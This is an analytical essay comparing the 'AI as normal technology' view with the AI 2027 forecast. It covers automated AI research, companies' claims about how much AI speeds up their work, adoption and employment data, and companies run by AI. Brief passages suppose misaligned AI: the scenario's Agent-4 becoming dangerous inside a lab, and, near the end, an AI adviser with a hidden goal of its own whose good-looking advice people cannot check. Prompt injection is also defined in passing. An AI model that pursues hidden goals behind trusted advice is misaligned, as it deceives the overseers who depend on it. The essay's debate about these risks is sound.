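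Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30 per cent chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would take new science as well as more engineering. One possible reason is that a program can check whether code passes its tests, but nobody has a similar check for whether research matters. Even if it did take new science, they guess that people alone would need 2 to 15 years, because researchers have overcome many similar barriers in the past decade.

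People who see AI as normal technology think the slow part is larger than this, and that it may grow. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's job to begin with. If AI did that third instantly, the whole job would go only 1.5 times faster. The rest is working out what to build and understanding the result well enough to take responsibility for it, and he thinks both are arguably growing as code gets easier to produce. An AI laboratory has fewer customers to consult than a software company, so the share is probably different there. But something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck, and the company cites Amdahl's law.

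### Ideas that are hard to check

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research means proportionally more progress. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but that the field has a history of concentrating on popular ideas. It neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer design has dominated for most of the past ten years despite well-known limitations. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more.

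The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research could stall through conformity but sees little sign of this yet. It is hard to say whether automation would make research more or less conformist. Models that learned from the existing literature might repeat its fashions, or cheap AI labour might let a company try ideas that no human researcher would risk a career on.

By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had become more pessimistic about the research problems, writing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that there were many more fundamental challenges than they had realised. Narayanan explains in his keynote which ones he has in mind. AI improves fastest at tasks with a checkable answer, so he thinks near-term self-improvement could make AI much quicker and more efficient, but creativity has no such check. He adds that a person stuck on a problem can sleep on it and come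 back with a better way of picturing it, which today's models can't do. He calls these ideas hypotheses that need testing.

Anthropic argues that AI research rarely depends on flashes of insight. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* acknowledged that a few ideas such as the transformer changed the field, but said they come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which Anthropic's Claude models now do well. Anthropic therefore expects progress to compound even if people keep choosing the direction. This is plausible for the next few years, but less convincing for progress that would take people more than a century, which would presumably need several ideas as important as the transformer.

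### If the better model arrives

Even if the doubters are wrong about the last tenth and a company builds a vastly better model within months, Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't expect the world to change at once, since people would still have to build products and change how they work.

Narayanan separates four things that people often confuse: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He says none of them implies any of the others. A model that designs its successor overnight could propose a cancer drug the next morning, but testing it would often still require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

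The AI Futures Project replies that slow adoption in most of the world wouldn't make much difference to its argument. The adopters that matter most in its scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies are good at using AI and face little regulation, so nothing in particular stops them from using each new model to help develop the next. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

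On economic growth, the normal-technology answer seems better, at least for a few years, because even brilliant lobbying can't shorten some delays, such as the time a patient's disease takes to progress. But it does little to answer the fear about safety. Agent-4 becomes dangerous inside OpenBrain before any customer has used it, so slow adoption elsewhere offers no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have to rely on control of the system itself. In their joint statement in Asterisk, both teams agreed that rapid gains in capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if they happened in secret.

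### What the companies say about themselves

Much of the evidence on how much AI has sped up AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. They have the best data, but they also have a financial stake in the result.

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores quality. In March, 130 research staff estimated how much Anthropic's Mythos Preview model increased their output. The median estimate was about four times what they would have produced without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

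METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is also wary of such polls. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, mentions METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automates it completely.

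Anthropic's most recent estimate of the speedup for research as a whole is much lower than its figures for code. Its engineers merge eight times as much code, and its staff feel about four times as productive. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

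These claims could all be true. If AI makes half of the work four times faster, the work as a whole goes 1.6 times faster. For now, the evidence fits the normal-technology view, in which removing one bottleneck exposes another. It also fits the early stages of *AI 2027*, since Kokotajlo and Lifland expected bottlenecks too.

Another of Anthropic's figures is rising much faster. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. Further increases in the share would matter more, because the last few percentage points would add the most speed.

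OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. The same day, the programmer Willison (2026) discussed a chart of daily AI spending per researcher, apparently at OpenAI, which rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guessed that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures how much researchers use AI, which may or may not match how much they benefit from it.

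### Experiments inside the laboratory

Anthropic has also compared Claude with its researchers on specific tasks. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

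Another test was closer to original research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

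To test research judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off in an unhelpful direction and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Mythos Preview had the better idea 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately chose moments when its staff had made a poor choice, so the score does not show that Claude has better research judgement than they do, and the improvement over five months is more informative.

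All of these tests had a clear measure of success, either from the start or in hindsight. They show that Claude is excellent at finding ways to reach a goal that someone else has defined, as Narayanan would expect.

### An outside test of open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) looks at problems without such a measure. Narayanan described the method in his keynote, shortly before the results came out. The agents get a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning question that human researchers have answered in a paper that is not yet online, so the agents can't have seen the answer. The judges are people who have thought about the question for months.

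Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering on two such questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor published the findings in their newsletter as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. That is a strong claim to base on two case studies. The judges were also comparing the agents' work with their own, which might have made them harsh, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Even so, the pattern fits the view that agents are much better at execution than at judgement.

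The AI Futures Project mentions some contrary evidence. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, but the tasks had verifiable answers. A good next experiment would be to repeat Kirgis and colleagues' test every few months with new models and with judges who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work.

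### Time horizons and what they leave out

The best-known outside measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may take much more or less time itself.

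Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It says the horizon now doubles about every four months, down from seven. If that continued, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 96 hours, or more than two working weeks, within a year.

Anthropic describes these as tasks that models can "reliably complete", but METR's standard is success half the time. A 50% success rate is less of a problem in research than in booking flights, because a company can often run ten attempts and keep the best, provided it can tell which one is best. METR's current tasks are also close to the limit of what they can measure, so it could say only that the horizon of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

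The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to its estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's best guess in August 2026 was that AI had doubled their speed, a gain equal to 1 times their speed without AI. He thinks this gain doubles every five months, and that engineers would be working about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19, by the time AI could replace them. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so AI could replace them by spring 2028.

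The result depends heavily on the starting figure. A METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The same calculation gives 2030 if it starts from 1.04, and autumn 2027 if it starts from the fourfold estimate by Anthropic's staff. Companies could measure this speedup today, and a careful study of their engineers would be more useful than another refinement of the model.

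### How *AI 2027* is doing

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that real progress was going about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to replace a company's software engineers in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which the scenario places in March 2027.

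The scenario was more accurate about numbers than about politics. It has China's best models about six months behind America's in mid-2026, and the real gap was about seven months. It also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by then, but the team has seen no sign of that. The largest error the team lists is in public attention to AI. One survey suggests attention hasn't risen at all, though the team suspects it picked a poor measure. The estimated speed-up in AI research is also well behind the scenario's schedule, partly because the team now thinks AI was helping less at the start than they had assumed.

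The team's forecasts have changed much more than its grades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had, in large part because the team expected smaller research speed-ups before that point. In April 2026 the team moved its forecasts earlier, and in August it moved them slightly earlier again.

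Progress at three-quarters of the scenario's speed is impressive for a forecast that many readers took for science fiction. But it is weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will follow, because everything the team has graded so far comes before one in the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected capabilities to keep rising quickly in this period. The scenario's distinctive prediction is that research speeds up 5-fold, then 25-fold and then 250-fold within eight months. Anthropic's estimate of the speedup so far is below 2-fold.

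### Whether Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that recursive self-improvement in methods was perhaps possible, but that automation was more likely to increase gradually than in a single decisive moment. Later that year, O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as saying that self-improvement would not be "an exception to these patterns", referring to the slow spread of earlier technologies.

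In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said that self-improvement was not a crux for its thesis, because better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the system. It also said that the field was nowhere near achieving self-improvement. But a footnote acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone did achieve it.

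The footnote and the main text are compatible only if the change in confidence is fairly small. Someone might raise their estimate of the chance that they are wrong from 10 per cent to 20 per cent and keep the same overall view. If the estimate rose much more than that, self-improvement would be a crux after all. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say how much theirs would rise.

In his keynote ten months later, Narayanan said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. According to the guide, self-improvement would be evidence that the authors had been wrong. Under the keynote's condition, such a break would mean that the framework no longer applies, but it could still have been right about the years before. That makes the view somewhat harder to refute.

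Narayanan hardly uses the exception in the rest of the talk. He argues at length that self-improvement would not automatically lead to superintelligence, and says there is "no world" in which a company's decision in a laboratory puts everyone out of work. That certainty is hard to reconcile with exempting a discontinuity that might begin in a laboratory. Perhaps he thinks such a discontinuity is conceivable but would require much more than self-improvement.

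He clearly sees self-improvement as closer than he once did. The guide said nobody was near it, whereas the keynote says companies can achieve it in the laboratory and that he takes their plans seriously. Part of this change may come from his definition, which now includes automatic tuning, a far easier task than replacing a worldwide research community. His main conclusion is still that the limits on AI's effects lie mostly outside the laboratory.

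Much now depends on what counts as a discontinuity. If Anthropic's research ran ten times faster for a year and the economy barely noticeably changed, Narayanan could reasonably say that the result vindicated his framework. Kokotajlo would say that the intelligence explosion had started and that the economy was the wrong place to look for evidence of it.

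## Adoption figures read as fast and as slow

Narayanan and Kapoor expect even a vastly better model to change the economy slowly, because so much has to happen after a laboratory builds it. The AI Futures Project thinks AI already appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that each side seems to grow more certain as evidence comes in. Better data ought to bring the two sides closer instead, since both claims concern things people can measure today.

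### From a new method to a changed workplace

The normal-technology account adapts an established theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages, roughly as follows.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
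| Innovation, or building products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | The capability-reliability gap |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys of users | People need time to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Self-driving cars spent two decades learning slowly at the product stage. Narayanan expects many other AI products to face the same delay, because models have already learned from the internet and now have to learn by doing.

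With factory electrification, the delay came at the last stage. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the economic historian Paul David, according to whom electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years afterwards. The motors worked, but they didn't make factories much more efficient. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and an owner who simply swapped the engine for an electric motor kept the old layout and most of its drawbacks. Efficiency improved when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them, and firms in many industries had to experiment to find out what worked.

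Some changes are even harder because no single firm can make them. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are clear.

The AI Futures Project replies that AI requires much less reorganisation than earlier technologies did. It argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that people can fit it into their work almost as easily as a lawyer consults a paralegal. If that is right, electrification is a poor guide, and firms should benefit from AI without changing much else. If the factory analogy holds instead, the large gains should go to firms that reorganise.

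### The evidence of 2025

Three pairs of figures dominated the argument in 2025. The first came from a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent within three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of these people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. (Each end of the productivity range is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, which implies that people got about 25 per cent more done while using AI.) A computer also cost a great deal, while anyone could try a chatbot for free. They say generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC, depending on how one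 measures adoption.

Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. He also cited American tariff policy. In April 2025 several news outlets reported that the White House might have used AI to set its tariffs, because the rates matched what four popular models recommended. The government denied it, but if it had been true, one chatbot session would have affected world trade.

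Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about productivity. Hours of use are the better measure for that, because a tool that people use for 2 per cent of the working week can't raise national output much unless those hours are unusually valuable. Alexander was writing mainly about influence over decisions, and hours of use are a bad measure of that for the reason he gives.

The second pair concerns ChatGPT. A widely shared chart shows it reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor call this perhaps the most misleading evidence. Instagram was of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix required a subscription. Two months was also too short for anyone to reorganise their work, and a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. Narayanan and Kapoor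 prefer to cite the use of "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Nearly a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

Neither side's figure proved a good guide to what came next. The growth curve did not stay flat, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Use of thinking models also rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably take this as evidence that good products matter more than raw capability. But it also means that one of their strongest examples of slow diffusion was largely a problem with the menu for choosing a model, which a company could fix in a single release. The number of weekly users is no better as a test, because it includes people who ask for one recipe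 and people who have rebuilt a business around the tool, without distinguishing between them.

The third pair is about doctors. Alexander cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and added that as a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area he found the number believable. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

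Differences in interpretation can't explain a gap this large, so the surveys probably asked different questions of different doctors. The two sides disagree less than it seems about what doctors do with AI. Alexander describes typing in a treatment plan and asking the AI to check it for red flags. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a sensible use even of unreliable AI, because the doctor can ignore a bad suggestion. Alexander calls it a deeper and more intimate use of AI than any hospital's risk-scoring software.

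Proponents of the normal-technology view generally reply that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effects depend on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling that AI is faster than earlier technologies as a cognitive bias, but they now concede that there is a good reason for it. People who heard about the internet in the 1990s had years to think about it while computers got cheaper, whereas people who hear about a new use for AI today can try it at once and so have to decide whether to, even if they usually decide not to.

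### Whether the boldest adopters are enough

Alexander's main objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. Their essay draws on about 50 cases in which institutions use software to predict what people will do, such as commit another crime or mistreat a child, so they can decide how to treat them. Most of these systems still use decades-old statistical methods, partly because newer ones are harder to check. Alexander thinks such slow adoption belongs to the 2010s, when a hospital that wanted AI had to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire specialists and train its staff. Today a doctor can consult a chatbot without the hospital's approval. Alexander thinks the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads. Days before he wrote, the social network X had released an untested update to its built-in AI, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly withdrew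 Grok, and millions of people went on consulting it after the company restored it.

The first of this objection's two claims is that individuals now bring AI into workplaces without waiting for permission, so it spreads faster than a study of institutions would suggest. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found some support for this in US Census Bureau data. In some firms, workers used AI for their own tasks although the firm had not adopted it in any of its functions. There were also firms that had adopted AI but whose workers did not use it for their own tasks.

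The other claim is that the average adopter hardly matters as long as the AI companies, the government and the armed forces adopt AI quickly. Alexander cited a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. He also cited $800 million in contracts between the Defense Department and four AI companies in mid-2025, which *AI 2027* had not expected until late 2026. Such contracts are good evidence that the armed forces intend to use AI, but weak evidence that they rely on it.

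Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that reckless adoption tends to provoke new rules. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading seems to have played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. This answer is most convincing when the first accident is survivable and public, and would be less reassuring about a military system or a model that a company uses only internally.

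Narayanan and Kapoor accept that criminals are bold adopters too. In May 2026 they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption. They therefore base their argument about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how much society invests in resilience.

No survey of ordinary firms could refute Alexander's second claim, because the laboratories could be using AI to build something dangerous even if a third of American companies had never used it.

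### How many firms use AI

The longest-running official series on AI adoption comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share of firms reporting that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in *any* business function, and this broader question raised the share to about 18 per cent.

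Since then the rise has been steady. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 17.3 per cent of firms used AI in mid-November 2025 and 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. At that rate, half of American firms would be using it by late 2029.

That would take about six years from the first survey, which is quick compared with the electrification of factories, but there is no sign so far of an explosion. Firms have also been good at predicting their own behaviour. Bonney and colleagues report that in the winter of 2025–26 firms expected adoption to reach 22 per cent within six months. In July it was just under that. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers the months to early May, 20 to 23 per cent of firms expected to be using AI six months later, which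 proved slightly too low.

The national figure combines firms that differ widely in their use of AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the latest surveys and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 per cent of those with fewer than five. He was updating a September 2025 chart that had seemed to show adoption among large companies falling from around 14 per cent to 12 per cent. People who took that dip as a sign of fading enthusiasm for AI read far too much into a few weeks of data.

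Other adoption figures are much higher. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compared three surveys from the end of 2025.

| What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that had used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Workers who used generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers who used it at work every day in the past week | 12% |
| Workers whose employer had adopted AI | 78% |

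A reader could correctly cite either 12 per cent or 78 per cent from this table. Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because most firms are tiny while most workers are in large ones. About 57 per cent of American firms have fewer than five employees, whereas the largest firms, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, employ more than half the workforce. These large firms also use AI the most.

Firm size probably explains less of the difference than Allen suggests. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by number of employees, adoption rose from 18 to 32 per cent, still far below the 78 per cent found in a survey of executives. The rest of the difference presumably comes from who answered and what they counted as use. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in a government form, but they may also, as Allen notes, feel pressure to report using AI.

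A survey's sample can affect its results even more than its wording. In The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86 per cent of 2,473 small businesses said they used AI, nearly four times the Census figure for such firms. All of them had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme for entrepreneurs, so they were not typical. Only 18 per cent of those using AI said they had fully integrated it into their core operations.

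In October 2026 the bureau had to change its question again, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The form now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this was formerly called AI. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share of firms that didn't know rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent in the first survey with the new wording, while the share saying yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent. Nobody has established that the new name caused the confusion. Researchers reserve the word for machines far beyond any person, but the order applies it to ordinary chatbots and forecasting software, so future readers of the series will need to know how firms understood it.

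These counts fit both worldviews. Narayanan has predicted that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, as the internet does now, so he could accept an adoption rate of 100 per cent. The internet took a few decades to do so, had small effects on productivity, and destroyed some professions while helping people in most others. *AI 2027* is also consistent with a low rate, because its scenario doesn't depend on adoption by ordinary firms.

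### Output, earnings and jobs

Data on what firms get from AI is more informative, and most of it still shows little change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

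In its August report *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings had not risen. This looks like the early decades of electrification, when the machinery had been installed but the gains were still to come. Firms could also be benefiting without making higher profits, for example if competitors all use the same tools and cut their prices.

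The same thing seems to be happening in software, where AI is strongest. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer two explanations for similar patterns in other fields. Earlier technologies have already sped up much of what a computer can easily speed up, so AI seldom improves the step that is holding everything else back. In competitive fields such as law, productivity gains can also feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, neither is better off and the judge has more to read.

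The software result is harder to reconcile with *AI 2027* than the user counts are, because *AI 2027* expects AI to transform coding first and programmers are among the most aggressive adopters. But the scenario concerns a handful of AI companies with fewer customers to consult, so the bottleneck may slow them less.

Employment data mostly shows little effect from AI. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7 per cent said it had no effect, 2.3 per cent said it had increased employment and 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

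Radiology is the best-known profession to have survived a prediction that AI would make it obsolete. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better than them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan finds it significant that nobody can explain this by naming a particular ability in which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, which would make it hard to predict employment from benchmark scores.

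Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. This can be true even if almost every firm reports no change in its total staff. A company that hires two fewer graduates and keeps everyone else may not think AI has reduced employment, and the effect would be concentrated in a few occupations. Firms might also have stopped hiring beginners in the same fields for other reasons, which are difficult to separate from AI.

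A gap of this size matters a great deal to the people affected, but it is only weak evidence for one worldview over the other. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the job market for junior programmers is terrible in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect severe losses in particular occupations, and they write that copywriters and translators had already suffered them by 2025.

A better test is whether firms have to reorganise before AI makes much difference to them. Bonney and colleagues found some early evidence that among firms that had adopted AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, and those that had integrated it more broadly tended to perform better. Using AI in business functions and investing in operations were associated with falling employment, but workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not, after controlling for those factors.

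This fits the factory analogy, since the effects appear where firms have changed how they operate. But the evidence is only a correlation, and successful firms may simply have more money to spend on AI. If firms that had changed nothing began to report large gains, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it would mean employers could add AI to their workforce as they would a new employee.

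Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. (Employees expect it to *raise* employment by 0.5 per cent.) Productivity gains several times larger by 2029 would be a serious problem for the view that adoption takes decades. Small gains would do less damage to *AI 2027*, since they could mean that the laboratories had not yet built strong AGI. If the laboratories had clearly built it by then and productivity was still rising by half a per cent a year, *AI 2027* would have to rely entirely on the claim that a few powerful adopters are enough.

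## A company that leaves its decisions to AI

Most firms that use AI give it small jobs. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in the magazine Asterisk in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discussed firms that would give it large ones. Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, worries much more than Narayanan about a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

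One exchange in it led to an argument on an online forum. A reader wrote that Narayanan was describing a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. The reader thought an AI able to do that must reason much as people do and so be AGI or close to it, which made "normal technology" an absurd name. Another reader answered that chief executives could leave their decisions to many AI systems, each good at something fairly narrow. Whether that would work depends on how general a skill high-level strategy is.

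The description came from Cotra, who asked whether competition might push companies to the point where "humans are CEOs on paper but must let their AI make all decisions". Narayanan replied that "we're definitely headed for that world", but that he wasn't sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to the internet, saying that a company that refused to go online today couldn't compete.

That comparison fits a milder claim than the one Cotra put to him. A company can depend completely on the internet without letting it decide whether to close a factory. Narayanan added that people's jobs would keep shifting towards whatever AI can't yet do, that this would take decades, and that it was premature to discuss companies run entirely by AI. Earlier in the conversation he had doubted that "running a successful company" is an ability AI could have even in theory, because success means having an edge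 over competitors, who could all use the same AI. He probably meant that companies will need AI's advice to compete, not that they will have to obey it.

His July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, supports this reading. He said there that a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, is "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned. He may have changed his mind between the two statements, but they are consistent if he never expected executives to become figureheads.

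### What would change Narayanan's mind

Cotra asked how he would react if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, and sent emails and booked flights well enough that he wanted to use it. He said it would significantly change his evaluation, because it would mean that about half a dozen barriers had been overcome within a year or two. These included unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email hijacks the agent reading it.

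The closest candidate is probably OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose first code appeared in November 2025. People use it to send emails, manage calendars, and book and check in to flights, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Willison (2026) noted that it had attracted 600 contributors in less than three months, but he quoted an entrepreneur promising a version that would need no technical skills and keep users' data safe, which suggests that the original fell short on both. OpenClaw does the kinds of task Cotra listed, but it doesn't clearly work out of the box. Narayanan said in the keynote that agents' reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years, and that his framework still held.

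Narayanan's second condition was about authority inside AI companies. Cotra imagined having full access to the companies' internal logs and experiments, and seeing AI rise quickly to the level of a team leader, make procurement decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development sounds like a step in that direction, but it covers supervised research, not purchasing or moving money. If outsiders could check it, this condition would be more useful than the first, because a popular assistant shows what AI can do for people but not how much they let it decide.

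He would also count it against his view if someone developed a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

### A tool, an agent and a signature

Suppose the chief executive of a furniture manufacturer signs an order to close a factory because an AI recommended it. People who expect superintelligence and people who see AI as normal technology would imagine this same order being signed in very different kinds of company.

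In the normal-technology company, AI is a tool. One system forecasts demand, another compares shipping costs and a third drafts the redundancy terms. People decided that closing a factory was an option, chose what to optimise and judged what the company owes the town. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this work of specification and oversight to grow. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that specifying a task is surprisingly hard, for example when commissioning software. They see a precedent in factories, where people once did the manual work and now monitor assembly lines, program robots and check quality. In his keynote, Narayanan compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, whose job is to understand and control the machine that does the lifting.

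In a company like the one in *AI 2027*, the adviser is an agent. Nobody on the staff can follow its reasoning well enough to check it, but its advice has been excellent for years, so the chief executive has good reason to approve closing the factory. If the agent had a goal of its own that required the closure, its advice could look exactly the same. The forum reader who thought this must be AGI allowed that it might technically be an "oracle", which answers questions and never acts. That restriction offers no protection if people carry out every answer. Many narrow tools would be safer, because people would have to combine their results and would notice when they conflicted.

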